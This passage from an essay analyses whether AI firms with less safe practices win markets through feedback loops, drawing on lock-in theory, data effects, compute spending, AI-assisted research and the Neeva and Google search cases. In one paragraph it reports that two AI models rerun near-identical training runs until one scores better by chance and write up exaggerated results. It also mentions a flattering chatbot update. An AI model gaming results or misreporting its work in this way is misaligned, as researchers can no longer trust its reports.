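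### Funding, loyal buyers and a head start

The two firms so far are identical apart from the edge, start level and live off their own sales. Relaxing each of these assumptions gives the following results, with the frontier cost left out:

| Change to the model | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Less safe firm settles at 56% | Less safe firm reaches 90% after about 45 periods | Less safe firm passes 90% in period 8 |
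| Outside money that keeps the firms level from the start | 6.3% of the safer firm's revenue each period | 5% | 3.3% |
| Each firm has loyal buyers worth 20% of the market | Less safe firm settles at 51% | Less safe firm settles at 52% | Less safe firm settles at 57% |
| Safer firm starts with 55% | Less safe firm still settles at 56% | Less safe firm reaches 90% after about 49 periods | Safer firm passes 90% in period 8 |

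Outside funding lets the safer firm spend more than its sales alone would allow. If the funding comes early, and only then, it costs least where feedback is strongest, because each extra dollar of spending brings in more revenue there. At *k* = 1.5, a subsidy of 3.3 per cent of revenue from the start keeps the firms level. If investors wait until after period 5, they have to add 28 per cent to the safer firm's revenue just to stop the gap from widening, and 74 per cent if they wait until after period 7.

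Money can also cover the frontier cost directly. At *k* = 0.8 the safer firm's shortfall never exceeds 1.1 per cent of market revenue, so a patient investor could keep it in business indefinitely at modest expense. At *k* = 1.5 the shortfall in period 8 is more than four times the firm's own revenue. An investor would need some reason to expect a recovery, and there is none in the model.

Real AI companies have raised far more money than a 5 per cent edge is worth in a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. For a firm with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 5 per cent edge is worth $2.5 billion a year, which $131 billion could cover for about 50 years. But most of Anthropic's cash is not spare, because the company has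 also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Investors also fund less safe firms, and if they prefer whichever firm is ahead, their money raises *k* instead of offsetting the edge.

Product differences reduce the number of buyers the firms compete for. In the table, 20 per cent of the market's revenue comes from buyers who will only use the safer product and another 20 per cent from buyers who will only use its rival. The firms compete for the remaining 60 per cent, so gains there raise the less safe firm's total revenue by less than before. At *k* = 1.5, this weakens the feedback enough that a lead no longer keeps growing, and the market settles at 57 to 43 instead of tipping.

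Smaller loyal groups don't have this effect. If each firm can count on only 10 per cent of the market, the less safe firm ends up with 84 per cent at *k* = 1.5. The safer firm then survives only if revenue from the other 16 per cent covers the frontier cost. A loyal niche also offers less security if the firm has to keep its product at the frontier to retain it.

The effect of a starting lead for the safer firm depends on the strength of feedback, *k*. At *k* = 0.8, the lead fades, and a safer firm that starts with 55 per cent of the market loses its lead by the third period. At *k* = 1, the lead only delays the firm's loss of the market. At *k* = 1.5, the lead can let the safer firm win instead, because its larger budget outweighs its rival's advantage.

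At *k* = 1.5, the safer firm needs a starting share of more than 52.4 per cent to win the market. Gottfried and Grosskinsky's formula for predicting the winner in a large market gives the same threshold. If the safer firm starts with 53 per cent, it has 90 per cent of the market by the twelfth period. If it starts with 52 per cent, the less safe firm has 90 per cent by the thirteenth. Strong feedback thus works against whichever firm falls behind, and a safer firm with a large enough lead benefits from it as much as a less safe firm would.

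### Arthur's model and the role of chance

If a point or two of market share can decide which firm wins, luck can too. The economist W. Brian Arthur made this argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His subject was *increasing returns*, which here means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

In the model, buyers arrive in random order and each chooses between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every buyer also considers how many people have already chosen each one. Suppose buyers value the technology they naturally prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Someone who naturally prefers B will then choose A once A is more than 20 adopters ahead.

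At first, buyers follow their own tastes, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Eventually a run of buyers with similar tastes puts one technology 21 adopters ahead. From then on, every buyer chooses it, whatever their taste. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. With these numbers, it happens after 441 buyers on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

Now let A be the less safe product, and suppose that 5 per cent more buyers naturally prefer it than prefer B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, gives a formula that puts A's chance of winning at 74 per cent. If each earlier adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, A's chance falls to 63 per cent. If each adds only 0.05, it rises to 88 per cent. Stronger feedback makes luck matter more because the market locks in sooner, before a small advantage has had much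 time to take effect.

The illustrative model above leaves out chance, so if firms start level, the one with an edge always wins. Arthur's version includes chance, so a less safe firm with a small edge is only more likely to win, and a safer firm that gets ahead by luck can keep the market.

Chance can also select the worse product. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further one, and that B starts at 8 and gains 0.2. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28 with the same number. Each buyer chose sensibly, but the group ended up with the inferior technology. In an early version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched or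 beaten petrol cars if they had been developed equally, but petrol gained a small temporary lead in the 1890s.

Other economists doubt that such cases are common. According to a legal reference article on FindLaw, lock-in in the economic sense requires an existing, superior alternative that people know about and could switch to without great cost. This test is hard to meet for typewriter keyboards or railway gauges. It is easier to meet in one respect when a product harms people other than its buyers, because the buyers have no selfish reason to switch even when switching is easy.

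Several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. His buyers choose once and keep what they chose, whereas someone can try a second chatbot in a minute. His technologies have no owners, so nobody can cut prices or copy a rival's improvement to stop the market from locking in. Lock-in also requires the benefits of adoption to keep growing, and Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if those benefits level off. Even when the benefits keep growing, lock-in may take a long time. In simulations of the model with 10,000 adopters, *Competing Technologies* (2010) found that the market always locked in, but often did not when the feedback from adoption was half as strong.

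The size of the market also affects how much luck matters. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a study of a related model, finds that early fluctuations can send a market either way when it starts with a handful of customers, but that a substantial starting share largely settles the result. More than a billion people already use chatbots, so the order in which individual users arrive will average out. Luck would have to come from larger events, such as a research breakthrough or a failed product launch.

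In the model, the effect of helping a firm that has fallen behind also depends on timing. Before lock-in, a small subsidy to either technology can change which one wins. After lock-in, a small subsidy has no effect because the gap in value is too wide for it to close. Arthur warned that a subsidy large enough to close the gap may drive out the leader instead of restoring a balance.

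## Data, compute and AI research as sources of a growing lead

In the growth model above, the exponent *k* is the strength of feedback, which determines whether a small lead stays small. An AI company's lead could reinforce itself through the data its users produce, the computing power its revenue buys, or the AI systems that help its researchers build the next model. Less safe practices can strengthen all three kinds of feedback. Tuning models for engagement produces more conversations to learn from, advertising brings in money for chips, and shorter testing can give researchers a better model sooner.

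### Learning from users

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms whose products improve with use. Customers are all alike, so in each period the firm with the better offer gets all of them. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f(N)* to a customer, where *s* is the product's value before any learning, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has served customers, and *f* is the firm's learning curve, which rises until more data stops helping.

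A product can learn from all its users, as when Google Maps uses every driver's journey to predict traffic for everyone, or from a single user, as when a Nest thermostat adjusts to a household's habits.

The firm that wins one period is further along its learning curve in the next, so it keeps winning. But the firm with more data does not always win the first period, because a firm that expects to improve a lot will sell at a loss to get customers. The winner is the firm whose product would have the higher average value over all future periods, with later periods counting for less, if it had every customer from now on.

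An example with invented numbers shows why the shape of the learning curve matters. Suppose the two products are equally good before learning, and each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The incumbent has reached the top of its curve, where learning adds 10 to its product's value.

| Entrant's learning curve | Value the entrant has learned so far | Average future value of its learning | Outcome |
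|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 a period to 10, like the incumbent's | 0 | 5.9 | Incumbent wins unless the entrant's product is otherwise better by 4.1 |
| The same | 8 | 9.7 | Incumbent wins unless the entrant's product is otherwise better by 0.3 |
| Rises by 2 a period to 20 | 0 | 11.7 | Entrant wins |

A lead in data helps a firm a lot while its rival is at the bottom of the learning curve, but very little once both are near the top. A rival that learns faster and for longer can overturn the lead, but only if firms are patient. If each period counted for 80 per cent as much as the one before, the 11.7 would fall to 7.1 and the incumbent would keep the market.

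The entrant must also be able to cut its price. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what each offers today, 10 against 0, and the incumbent would win. Free chatbots come close to this case, though a newcomer can still offer higher usage limits.

Real learning curves may be S-shaped, staying flat until a firm has enough data, then rising steeply, then flattening again. Hagiu and Wright find that if two firms have the same curve and neither has reached the steep part, anything that brings both closer to it helps the firm that is ahead. Once both are on the steep part, anything that brings them closer to the top helps the firm that is behind.

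With more than a billion people using chatbots, the leading firms have probably already gained most of the improvement that user data can bring to ordinary conversation. A firm with 51 per cent of users collects about 4 per cent more data than one with 49 per cent, which would improve its product very little. More data may still bring large improvements in newer uses, such as long tasks that an AI system carries out alone.

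Learning from each user individually produces the same winner for a different reason. The longer people stay, the better the product suits them and the more they lose by switching. When a product learns both from each user individually and across users, people also have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, even if leaving is free and easy. A chatbot that remembers its users and trains on everyone's conversations learns in both ways, so a widespread belief that one company will win could help it win.

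In the basic model, the firm that creates the most combined value for customers and firms, excluding harm to third parties, always wins.

### A head start of 200 users

In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers know what each product is worth. In *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020), firms have to discover what users like, and users judge firms by their record. The title refers to the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must decide whether to stay with the best one so far or try another.

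In the simulations, two firms have the same ten options for serving a user, such as ten ways to rank search results. Each option satisfies users with a fixed probability that the firms do not know. Both firms begin with 20 trial users. Then 2,000 more arrive one at a time, and each picks the firm with the higher average satisfaction among its last 100 users. Each firm sees only how its own users react.

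To isolate the effect of data, Aridor and colleagues gave one firm 200 extra users before its rival opened. The firm kept what it had learned from them, but they did not count towards its reputation. Without the head start, two firms that learned in the same way would each expect half the market. With it, the later firm got much less:

| How both firms learn | Many very good and very bad options | Options spread evenly between 25% and 75% | One option at 70%, nine at 50% |
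|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the option that looks best | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| The same, but try a random option 5% of the time | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 20% | 25% |

*Thompson sampling* is the most efficient of the three methods. It chooses each option with a probability equal to that option's estimated chance of being the best. A firm that uses it learns more from the same 200 users, so the head start is worth more.

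The gap grows because users react to any difference in reputation. A slightly better firm gets the next user, learns from that user and improves again, while its rival learns nothing. Aridor and colleagues call the rival's fate a "death spiral", and it can start almost immediately. In one set of runs, a firm using Thompson sampling and a firm that always used the best-looking option opened at the same time. In at least half of the runs, one firm got all 2,000 users.

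The firm using Thompson sampling got only 31 per cent of the market in those runs, although its method is better in the long term. Trying unfamiliar options disappoints some users early on, and the firm lost them before it could benefit from what it learned. When each firm had 250 trial users instead of 20, this firm's share rose to 72 per cent. A safer practice that makes a product less appealing at first could fail in the same way, even if users would have come to prefer it.

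The economist Hal Varian and others have objected to the idea of a data loop because data has diminishing returns, so the millionth conversation adds less than the thousandth. Aridor and colleagues reply that this argument applies to firms learning in isolation. When firms compete, a small early difference may determine which firm gets the users, and therefore the data, from then on.

Their reply is most convincing for a new market. A head start of 200 users is small compared with the 2,000 who come later, but it gives the first firm 11 times as much data as its rival when competition begins. The gap between the leading AI companies is far smaller. The simulated firms also get data only from their own users, whereas AI companies can lose users and still have training data, because they pay people to write good answers and train models on problems whose solutions software can check.

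Nor does every user's reaction improve a product. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 came partly from training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

The spiral also weakens if some users ignore reputation. Aridor and colleagues reran the contest between the two methods with one user in ten choosing a firm at random. The firm using Thompson sampling then had 43 per cent of the market after 2,000 users and 76 per cent after 10,000. Without users who chose at random, its share stayed at about 30 per cent.

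### Buying chips before the revenue arrives

In the second loop, more revenue means more money for compute, or computing power, which keeps growth going (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The loop's strength depends on how much the extra compute improves the model and how many more customers the better model attracts. For example, if a firm with twice its rival's budget earned one and a half times as much revenue, *k* would be about 0.6 and part of any lead would fade.

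AI companies commit to buying far more compute than their current revenue could pay for. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports on the amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

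That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments run for roughly two decades, so equal instalments would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, about a sixth of the total, so future customers and investors will have to supply the rest.

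Current revenue therefore matters less, for now, than in a model where firms fund themselves from their own sales. Differences in growth are also much larger than the advantage from advertising. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, even though Anthropic carries no ads. Anthropic's growth has since slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but even the lower quarterly rate would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year.

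Investors judge a company's prospects partly by its current revenue, so an extra dollar of revenue can bring in more than a dollar of investment. If they value a firm at 20 times its annual revenue, an extra $1 billion in revenue makes a 10 per cent stake worth $2 billion more. By selling such a stake, the firm would have $3 billion more to spend on chips, made up of the $1 billion in revenue and the extra $2 billion from the sale.

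Firms that can sign long contracts for compute also have an advantage. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A firm that suppliers and investors trust less may have to keep paying the higher price.

Long contracts are also risky because a firm can cut its marketing budget when sales disappoint but may be unable to get out of a data-centre lease. Investors' money delays the time when revenue has to cover costs, but large commitments make a shortfall more dangerous when that time comes. A safer firm can give up some revenue for years if investors expect it to do well eventually, but it is in trouble if they decide that its safer practice will hold it back permanently.

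### AI that speeds up AI research

In the newest loop, a company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps it build a better model sooner. This loop is also the hardest to measure, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the few outside examinations of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

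METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

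Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to measure, and progress on them may not carry over to messier work.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models can do a harder part of AI research, inventing a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without internet access, and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique.

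GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated their results. A human researcher would have had to check all their work. Newer models, which had probably been trained on the published paper, did better but still did not match its result.

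METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible if AI mainly speeds up the work that surrounds a new idea. Speeding up only part of a job limits the total gain. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader supposes that half of a researcher's job is coding. If each piece of code needs its share of the other work, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

The limit may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and a month later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

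A company gains a lead by using AI in its research only if its own model is a better research assistant than its rivals' models, since rivals can speed up their work in the same way. OpenAI also uses its models throughout its development work, according to The Decoder. Some evidence suggests that models differ greatly as research assistants. In tests by Prime Intellect, an AI company, no model produced a fundamentally new method, but models differed widely in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results.

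### What three months of testing costs

The faster AI progresses, the further behind a firm falls by waiting. Suppose a safer firm tests every model for three months longer than its rival but otherwise works at the same speed. Its products are always three months behind. If progress doubles in speed, those three months bring as much improvement as six did before.

The cost in revenue depends on how often new models appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm used to release a model every six months, that each model earned 10 per cent more than the last, and that faster progress shortens the wait between models without changing the size of the step. METR's range of estimates then gives the following results:

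| Speed of progress | Months between models | Improvement missed, in months at the old speed | Safer firm's revenue compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 6 | 3 | 4.5% lower |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.4% lower |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 | 9% lower |
| 2.9 times | 2.1 | 8.7 | 13% lower |

When the speed doubles, the safer firm goes from being one model behind half of the time to being one model behind all of the time. Being behind all of the time costs it more than OpenAI gains from advertising.

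This loss stays the same from year to year if the firm's researchers can use each new model while testers examine it. If the researchers have to wait too, the firm falls further behind. Suppose each new model makes research 10 per cent faster. At twice the old speed, the firm's researchers are always using the previous model, so they lose just over a month of progress a year. The loss then grows, because slower research produces worse models for the next round of research.

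The firm could avoid this by letting its researchers use models before it has finished testing them. That would itself be a less safe practice if a model could do damage inside the company.

AI could also speed up the tests. If three months of testing were cut to six weeks, the revenue loss at twice the old speed would return to 4.5 per cent. AI can probably shorten automated tests, but it cannot shorten a trial that follows how people behave over several weeks.

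### How rivals catch up

No company has yet pulled far ahead technically. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Claude model. Three companies would be unlikely to be this close if the feedback loops had strongly favoured the leader for years. But AI has only recently begun contributing to research, and strong feedback can quickly turn a near tie into a clear lead.

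Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models match the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the delay is similar in other fields, a leading company can charge high prices only for abilities its models gained in the past six months or so. But the gap in ability can widen even if the delay stays constant, because when progress is twice as fast, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to.

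Rivals can also imitate the leader through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of another firm's model. This gives them some of the benefit of the leader's research without having to repeat it. Methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. Anthropic evidently considers this a threat, since it said it redacted METR's evidence to remove information that could help other developers.

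If imitation removes a third of any lead in each period, feedback of *k* = 1.2, which would otherwise have produced a monopoly, acts roughly like feedback of *k* = 0.8. A 5 per cent edge then leads to a 56 to 44 split of the market.

Hagiu and Wright analyse a similar policy, under which the incumbent may be required in any period to give the entrant its data. If the entrant's product is slightly better apart from the data, the entrant loses until it receives the data and wins from then on. Imitation could likewise rescue a safer firm whose only weakness is a shortage of data, but not one whose customers simply prefer the less safe product, because they would still prefer it once the data was equal. Imitation may even spread the less safe practice, if a model trained on a flattering rival's answers learns to flatter users too.

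The prospect of catching up later also gives the entrant less reason to sell at a loss now to win customers, so the incumbent faces less pressure on its prices. Hagiu and Wright find that customers can end up worse off as a result.

Customers who use several providers can speed up or slow the growth of a lead. A business that can send each task to any of three models will move its work as soon as one of them improves, so a small difference in quality shifts more revenue and strengthens the feedback. But if the business divides its work among the three, the weaker firms keep some income and data, much as the random users in the simulations kept the slower starter in the market.

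Easy switching also pushes prices down, which leaves AI firms less money for chips. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been a cause. The $600 million is about 3.5 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, not far below the share of its revenue that OpenAI earns from ads.

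Individual users may be slower than businesses to switch AI providers. Someone who has used one chatbot for a year would have to start again with another that has no information about them, and the better a chatbot's memory becomes, the more they would lose by leaving.

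## Ad-free search engines

Switching search engines takes about a minute, and most people lose nothing by it. Even so, Neeva, an ad-free American search engine, could not persuade enough people to switch, and it closed in June 2023.

Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan, both formerly of Google, founded Neeva in 2019. Ramaswamy had run Google's advertising and commerce business for 15 years, according to Greylock, a venture capital firm that he joined in 2018 and that later backed Neeva. Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine* reports that he thought the pursuit of ad revenue had made Google's results worse. Neeva planned to charge for subscriptions instead of selling ads, and it promised not to track its users. It raised about $77 million, and Localogy's *Neeva is Now a Former ‘Google Killer’* lists Sequoia Capital and the founder of LinkedIn among the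 other backers.

Neeva launched in the United States in June 2021 at $4.95 a month, and soon added a free version to attract more people. It expanded to Europe in October 2022. In January 2023 it began answering questions with AI-written summaries that cited their sources, a month before Microsoft announced a similar feature for Bing. Neeva claimed more than 600,000 users, according to Mezha.Media, but the vast majority were on the free plan.

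The founders announced the closure in May 2023, saying they no longer saw a way to build a sustainable business in consumer search. Ramaswamy also blamed the funding environment. TechRadar's *Private search engine Neeva to give up its dream of replacing Google* (2023) relayed a report that Snowflake, a data company, was in advanced talks to buy the firm. Snowflake bought it within days for about $185 million, more than twice what Neeva had raised, so its engineers and technology were still worth a good deal even though its public search engine had failed as a business.

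### Paying was easier than trying

gHacks' *Neeva shuts down its search engine to focus on AI products* drew the obvious conclusion, that too few people would pay for search without ads. The founders said nearly the opposite. In its closing statement, Neeva called getting people to pay "a less difficult problem" than getting them to try a new search engine at all. Changing the default search engine in a browser was needlessly awkward, and many people did not know the difference between a search engine and a browser.

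Neeva's users had already sought out an ad-free search engine and liked it enough to stay, so it isn't very surprising that persuading them to pay was "less difficult" than persuading other people to try it. That doesn't mean enough of them paid. If one user in ten had subscribed, Neeva would have earned about $3.6 million a year, or $71,000 for each of its 50 employees, before computing costs. To earn $300,000 per employee, it would have needed about 250,000 subscribers, two-fifths of its users.

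Still, an experiment with a different search engine supports the founders' account. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid some Google users to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards, 33 per cent chose to keep it. When the researchers made other Google users choose between search engines, without paying them to try Bing first, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. People who had not tried Bing seem to have underrated it. But Bing is free and carries ads, so the experiment can't show how many people would have paid for Neeva.

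### Ads, defaults and data

Much of what is publicly known about Google's search business comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. The Justice Department cites many of his findings in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief presents one side of the case, but the figures cited from it below are the judge's.

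Google had three advantages over Neeva: it earned more from each user, paid to be the default search engine, and learned from far more searches.

The gap in revenue per user was much larger than the 4 to 6 per cent that advertising adds at OpenAI. Mehta put Google's ad revenue at more than $146 billion in 2021. Americans accounted for 46 per cent of the total revenue of Google's parent company. If they accounted for the same share of Google's ad revenue, Google earned roughly $220 from each American internet user that year. A Neeva subscriber paid $59.40 a year, and most Neeva users paid nothing.

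But ads cannot fully explain Neeva's small size. Bing carries ads and has Microsoft's money, yet it handled only 6 per cent of American searches in 2020, compared with nearly 90 per cent for Google. On mobile devices, Bing's share was 1.3 per cent.

Google's second advantage helps explain why. By 2021 it was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year to be their default search engine, almost four times what it spent on everything else in search. Around half of American searches went through these defaults. Another fifth came through copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that people had downloaded themselves.

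Mehta found that users rarely change the default, and that many do not know they have one. In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple made another search engine the default. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the freedom to choose another default while still receiving a share of Google's ad revenue, but Google refused.

Neeva could not have outbid Google for these placements. Google paid distributors about 18 per cent of its ad revenue, or roughly $40 a year for each American user on the same rough assumptions. If Apple had made Neeva the default and 5 per cent of the people who then used it had subscribed, Neeva would have earned about $3 a year per user. To match Google's $40, it would have needed two-thirds of those users to subscribe and would have had to give Apple all the revenue.

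Refusing ads deprived Neeva of revenue, but it did the most harm by leaving Neeva without the money that search engines use to pay for placement where people first encounter them. Google's defence unintentionally supports this. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most ad revenue. An ad-free search engine can compete on user experience but has no ad revenue to offer them.

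Google is right that quality also mattered. Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine in the industry, and people who download Chrome onto a Windows computer are choosing it over a preinstalled browser that defaults to Bing.

The third advantage was data. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva was far smaller than Microsoft, with 600,000 users. If each had searched three times a day, Neeva would have handled about 660 million searches a year. At the rate of 5 trillion searches a year that Google reported in 2025, Google would handle that many in a little over an hour.

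It is less clear that this gap drove Neeva out. Mehta found that rivals without Google's volume of searches are at a lasting disadvantage, but also that a little more data can meaningfully improve a small search engine. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing as much data as Google would raise the share of Bing searches that end in a click by little more than one percentage point. Neeva's founders did not list poor results among their reasons for closing. If people who tried Neeva had found it much worse than Google, Neeva should have had the most trouble getting them to pay.

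Over time, the three advantages reinforce one another. More searches improve the results and make ads more relevant, which brings in more revenue. That revenue pays for more default placements, which lead to more searches. In the growth model, defaults raise *k*, the strength of feedback, because they turn extra revenue directly into extra users.

### What the court changed

Mehta's remedies address data and, in part, defaults. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell Chrome, and he entered a final judgment that December. For six years, Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results, a service called *syndication*. Companies that make generative AI products and plan to compete with search engines can also qualify. Google may still pay to be the default but may no longer demand exclusivity.

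The Justice Department had wanted a ban on those payments. Mehta acknowledged that without one, distributors would have reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. He refused the ban anyway, partly because it could harm the companies that receive the money, but left open reconsidering it later.

Google appealed the ruling in January 2026 and asked to put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and the states appealed in February and are asking the appeals court to order the payment ban. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* covers a filing in which the states argue that, without the ban, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports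 that the two sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December.

These remedies would have helped Neeva only a little. It could have bought Google's results instead of building so much itself, and a phone maker could have offered Neeva alongside Google. But the phone maker would still have earned more by steering people to Google, and Neeva would still have had to persuade people to try it.

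### How Kagi and DuckDuckGo survived

Kagi, another search engine without ads, supports itself through subscriptions. It charges $5 a month for 300 searches or $10 for unlimited use, and passed 50,000 paying members in mid-2025. DuckDuckGo, founded in 2008, carries ads but chooses them based on the current search and does not track people from one search to the next. It handles about 3 billion searches a month and said in 2021 that its revenue exceeded $100 million a year.

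| | Neeva | Kagi | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of income | Subscriptions, with a free version | Subscriptions | Ads without tracking |
| Size | 600,000 users, most not paying | 50,000 paying members | 3 billion searches a month |
| Yearly revenue | $3.6 million if one user in ten paid | $6 million if members pay $10 a month on average | More than $100 million |
| Source of results | Largely its own index | Mostly other companies, plus small indexes of its own | Largely Bing |

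Kagi may have earned more than Neeva with a twelfth of the users, because it offers only a short free trial. Neeva's main problem was getting people to try the product. Its free version made that easier, but Neeva then had to pay for the searches of several hundred thousand people who brought in no revenue.

Kagi also needed less money to start. Its founder put in about $3 million, and Kagi later raised about $2.5 million from its users. Those investors presumably want the search engine to exist, and they can accept slow growth. Neeva raised venture capital, whose investors usually need a return of many times what they put in, and Ramaswamy said one reason for closing was doubt that Neeva could keep growing quickly. A company with Neeva's product and Kagi's investors might have cut staff and kept operating.

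The two survivors, Kagi and DuckDuckGo, also avoid most of the cost of building a frontier search engine by buying results, which they pay for in proportion to how much people search. Google spent roughly $7 billion on search in 2021, apart from its payments to distributors, and no company of Kagi's size could spend even a hundredth of that. But buying results makes them depend on much larger rivals, which can raise their prices or stop selling. Microsoft closed its general service for buying Bing results in August 2025, although large customers such as DuckDuckGo kept their own contracts.

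DuckDuckGo gave up less than Neeva did, dropping only the tracking, which it considered the harmful part of the practice. On the figures above, it earns about 0.3 cents per search, while a Kagi member on the cheapest plan who uses all 300 searches pays 1.7 cents. But hardly anyone pays for Kagi, whereas DuckDuckGo is free and has kept most of the customers that a subscription would have put off. That makes it the more encouraging case for a safer firm, although its share of American searches is still only around 2 per cent.

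### When clearly labelled ads won

Google was once the more scrupulous competitor. In 1998, when its founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, were graduate students at Stanford, they predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their search engine's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

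They thought it even worse to sell places in the results themselves, because users cannot tell which sites have paid. Several search engines did this around 2000. GoTo, later renamed Overture, auctioned the top places and supplied its paid listings to large portals, some of which labelled them vaguely or not at all. Other search engines charged sites to be included in their index.

Google began selling ads about two years after its founders criticised the practice. But it labelled the ads "Sponsored Links", kept them apart from the search results, and did not accept payment for ranking in those results. In 2002 Overture still had more revenue than Google, about $670 million to $440 million. The next year Google's revenue more than tripled, and Yahoo bought Overture.

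Most users did not know about paid placement, so they could not reward search engines for being honest about it. In June 2002 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, responded to a complaint about undisclosed paid placement. Their letter cited a survey in which 60 per cent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. The staff took no formal action but urged search companies to separate paid results clearly from the rest.

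Users could see that Google's results were better, and Google's refusal to sell places in them helped keep them better. Google also found a way to make relevant ads profitable. Overture ranked ads by how much the advertiser bid for each click, while from 2002 Google also counted how often people clicked. Suppose one advertiser bids $1 and 1 per cent of viewers click, while another bids 50 cents and 4 per cent click. Over a thousand views, the first ad earns $10 and the second earns $20. Overture would put the first ad on top. Google would put the second on top, because it earns twice as much, and it is also more useful to the person searching.

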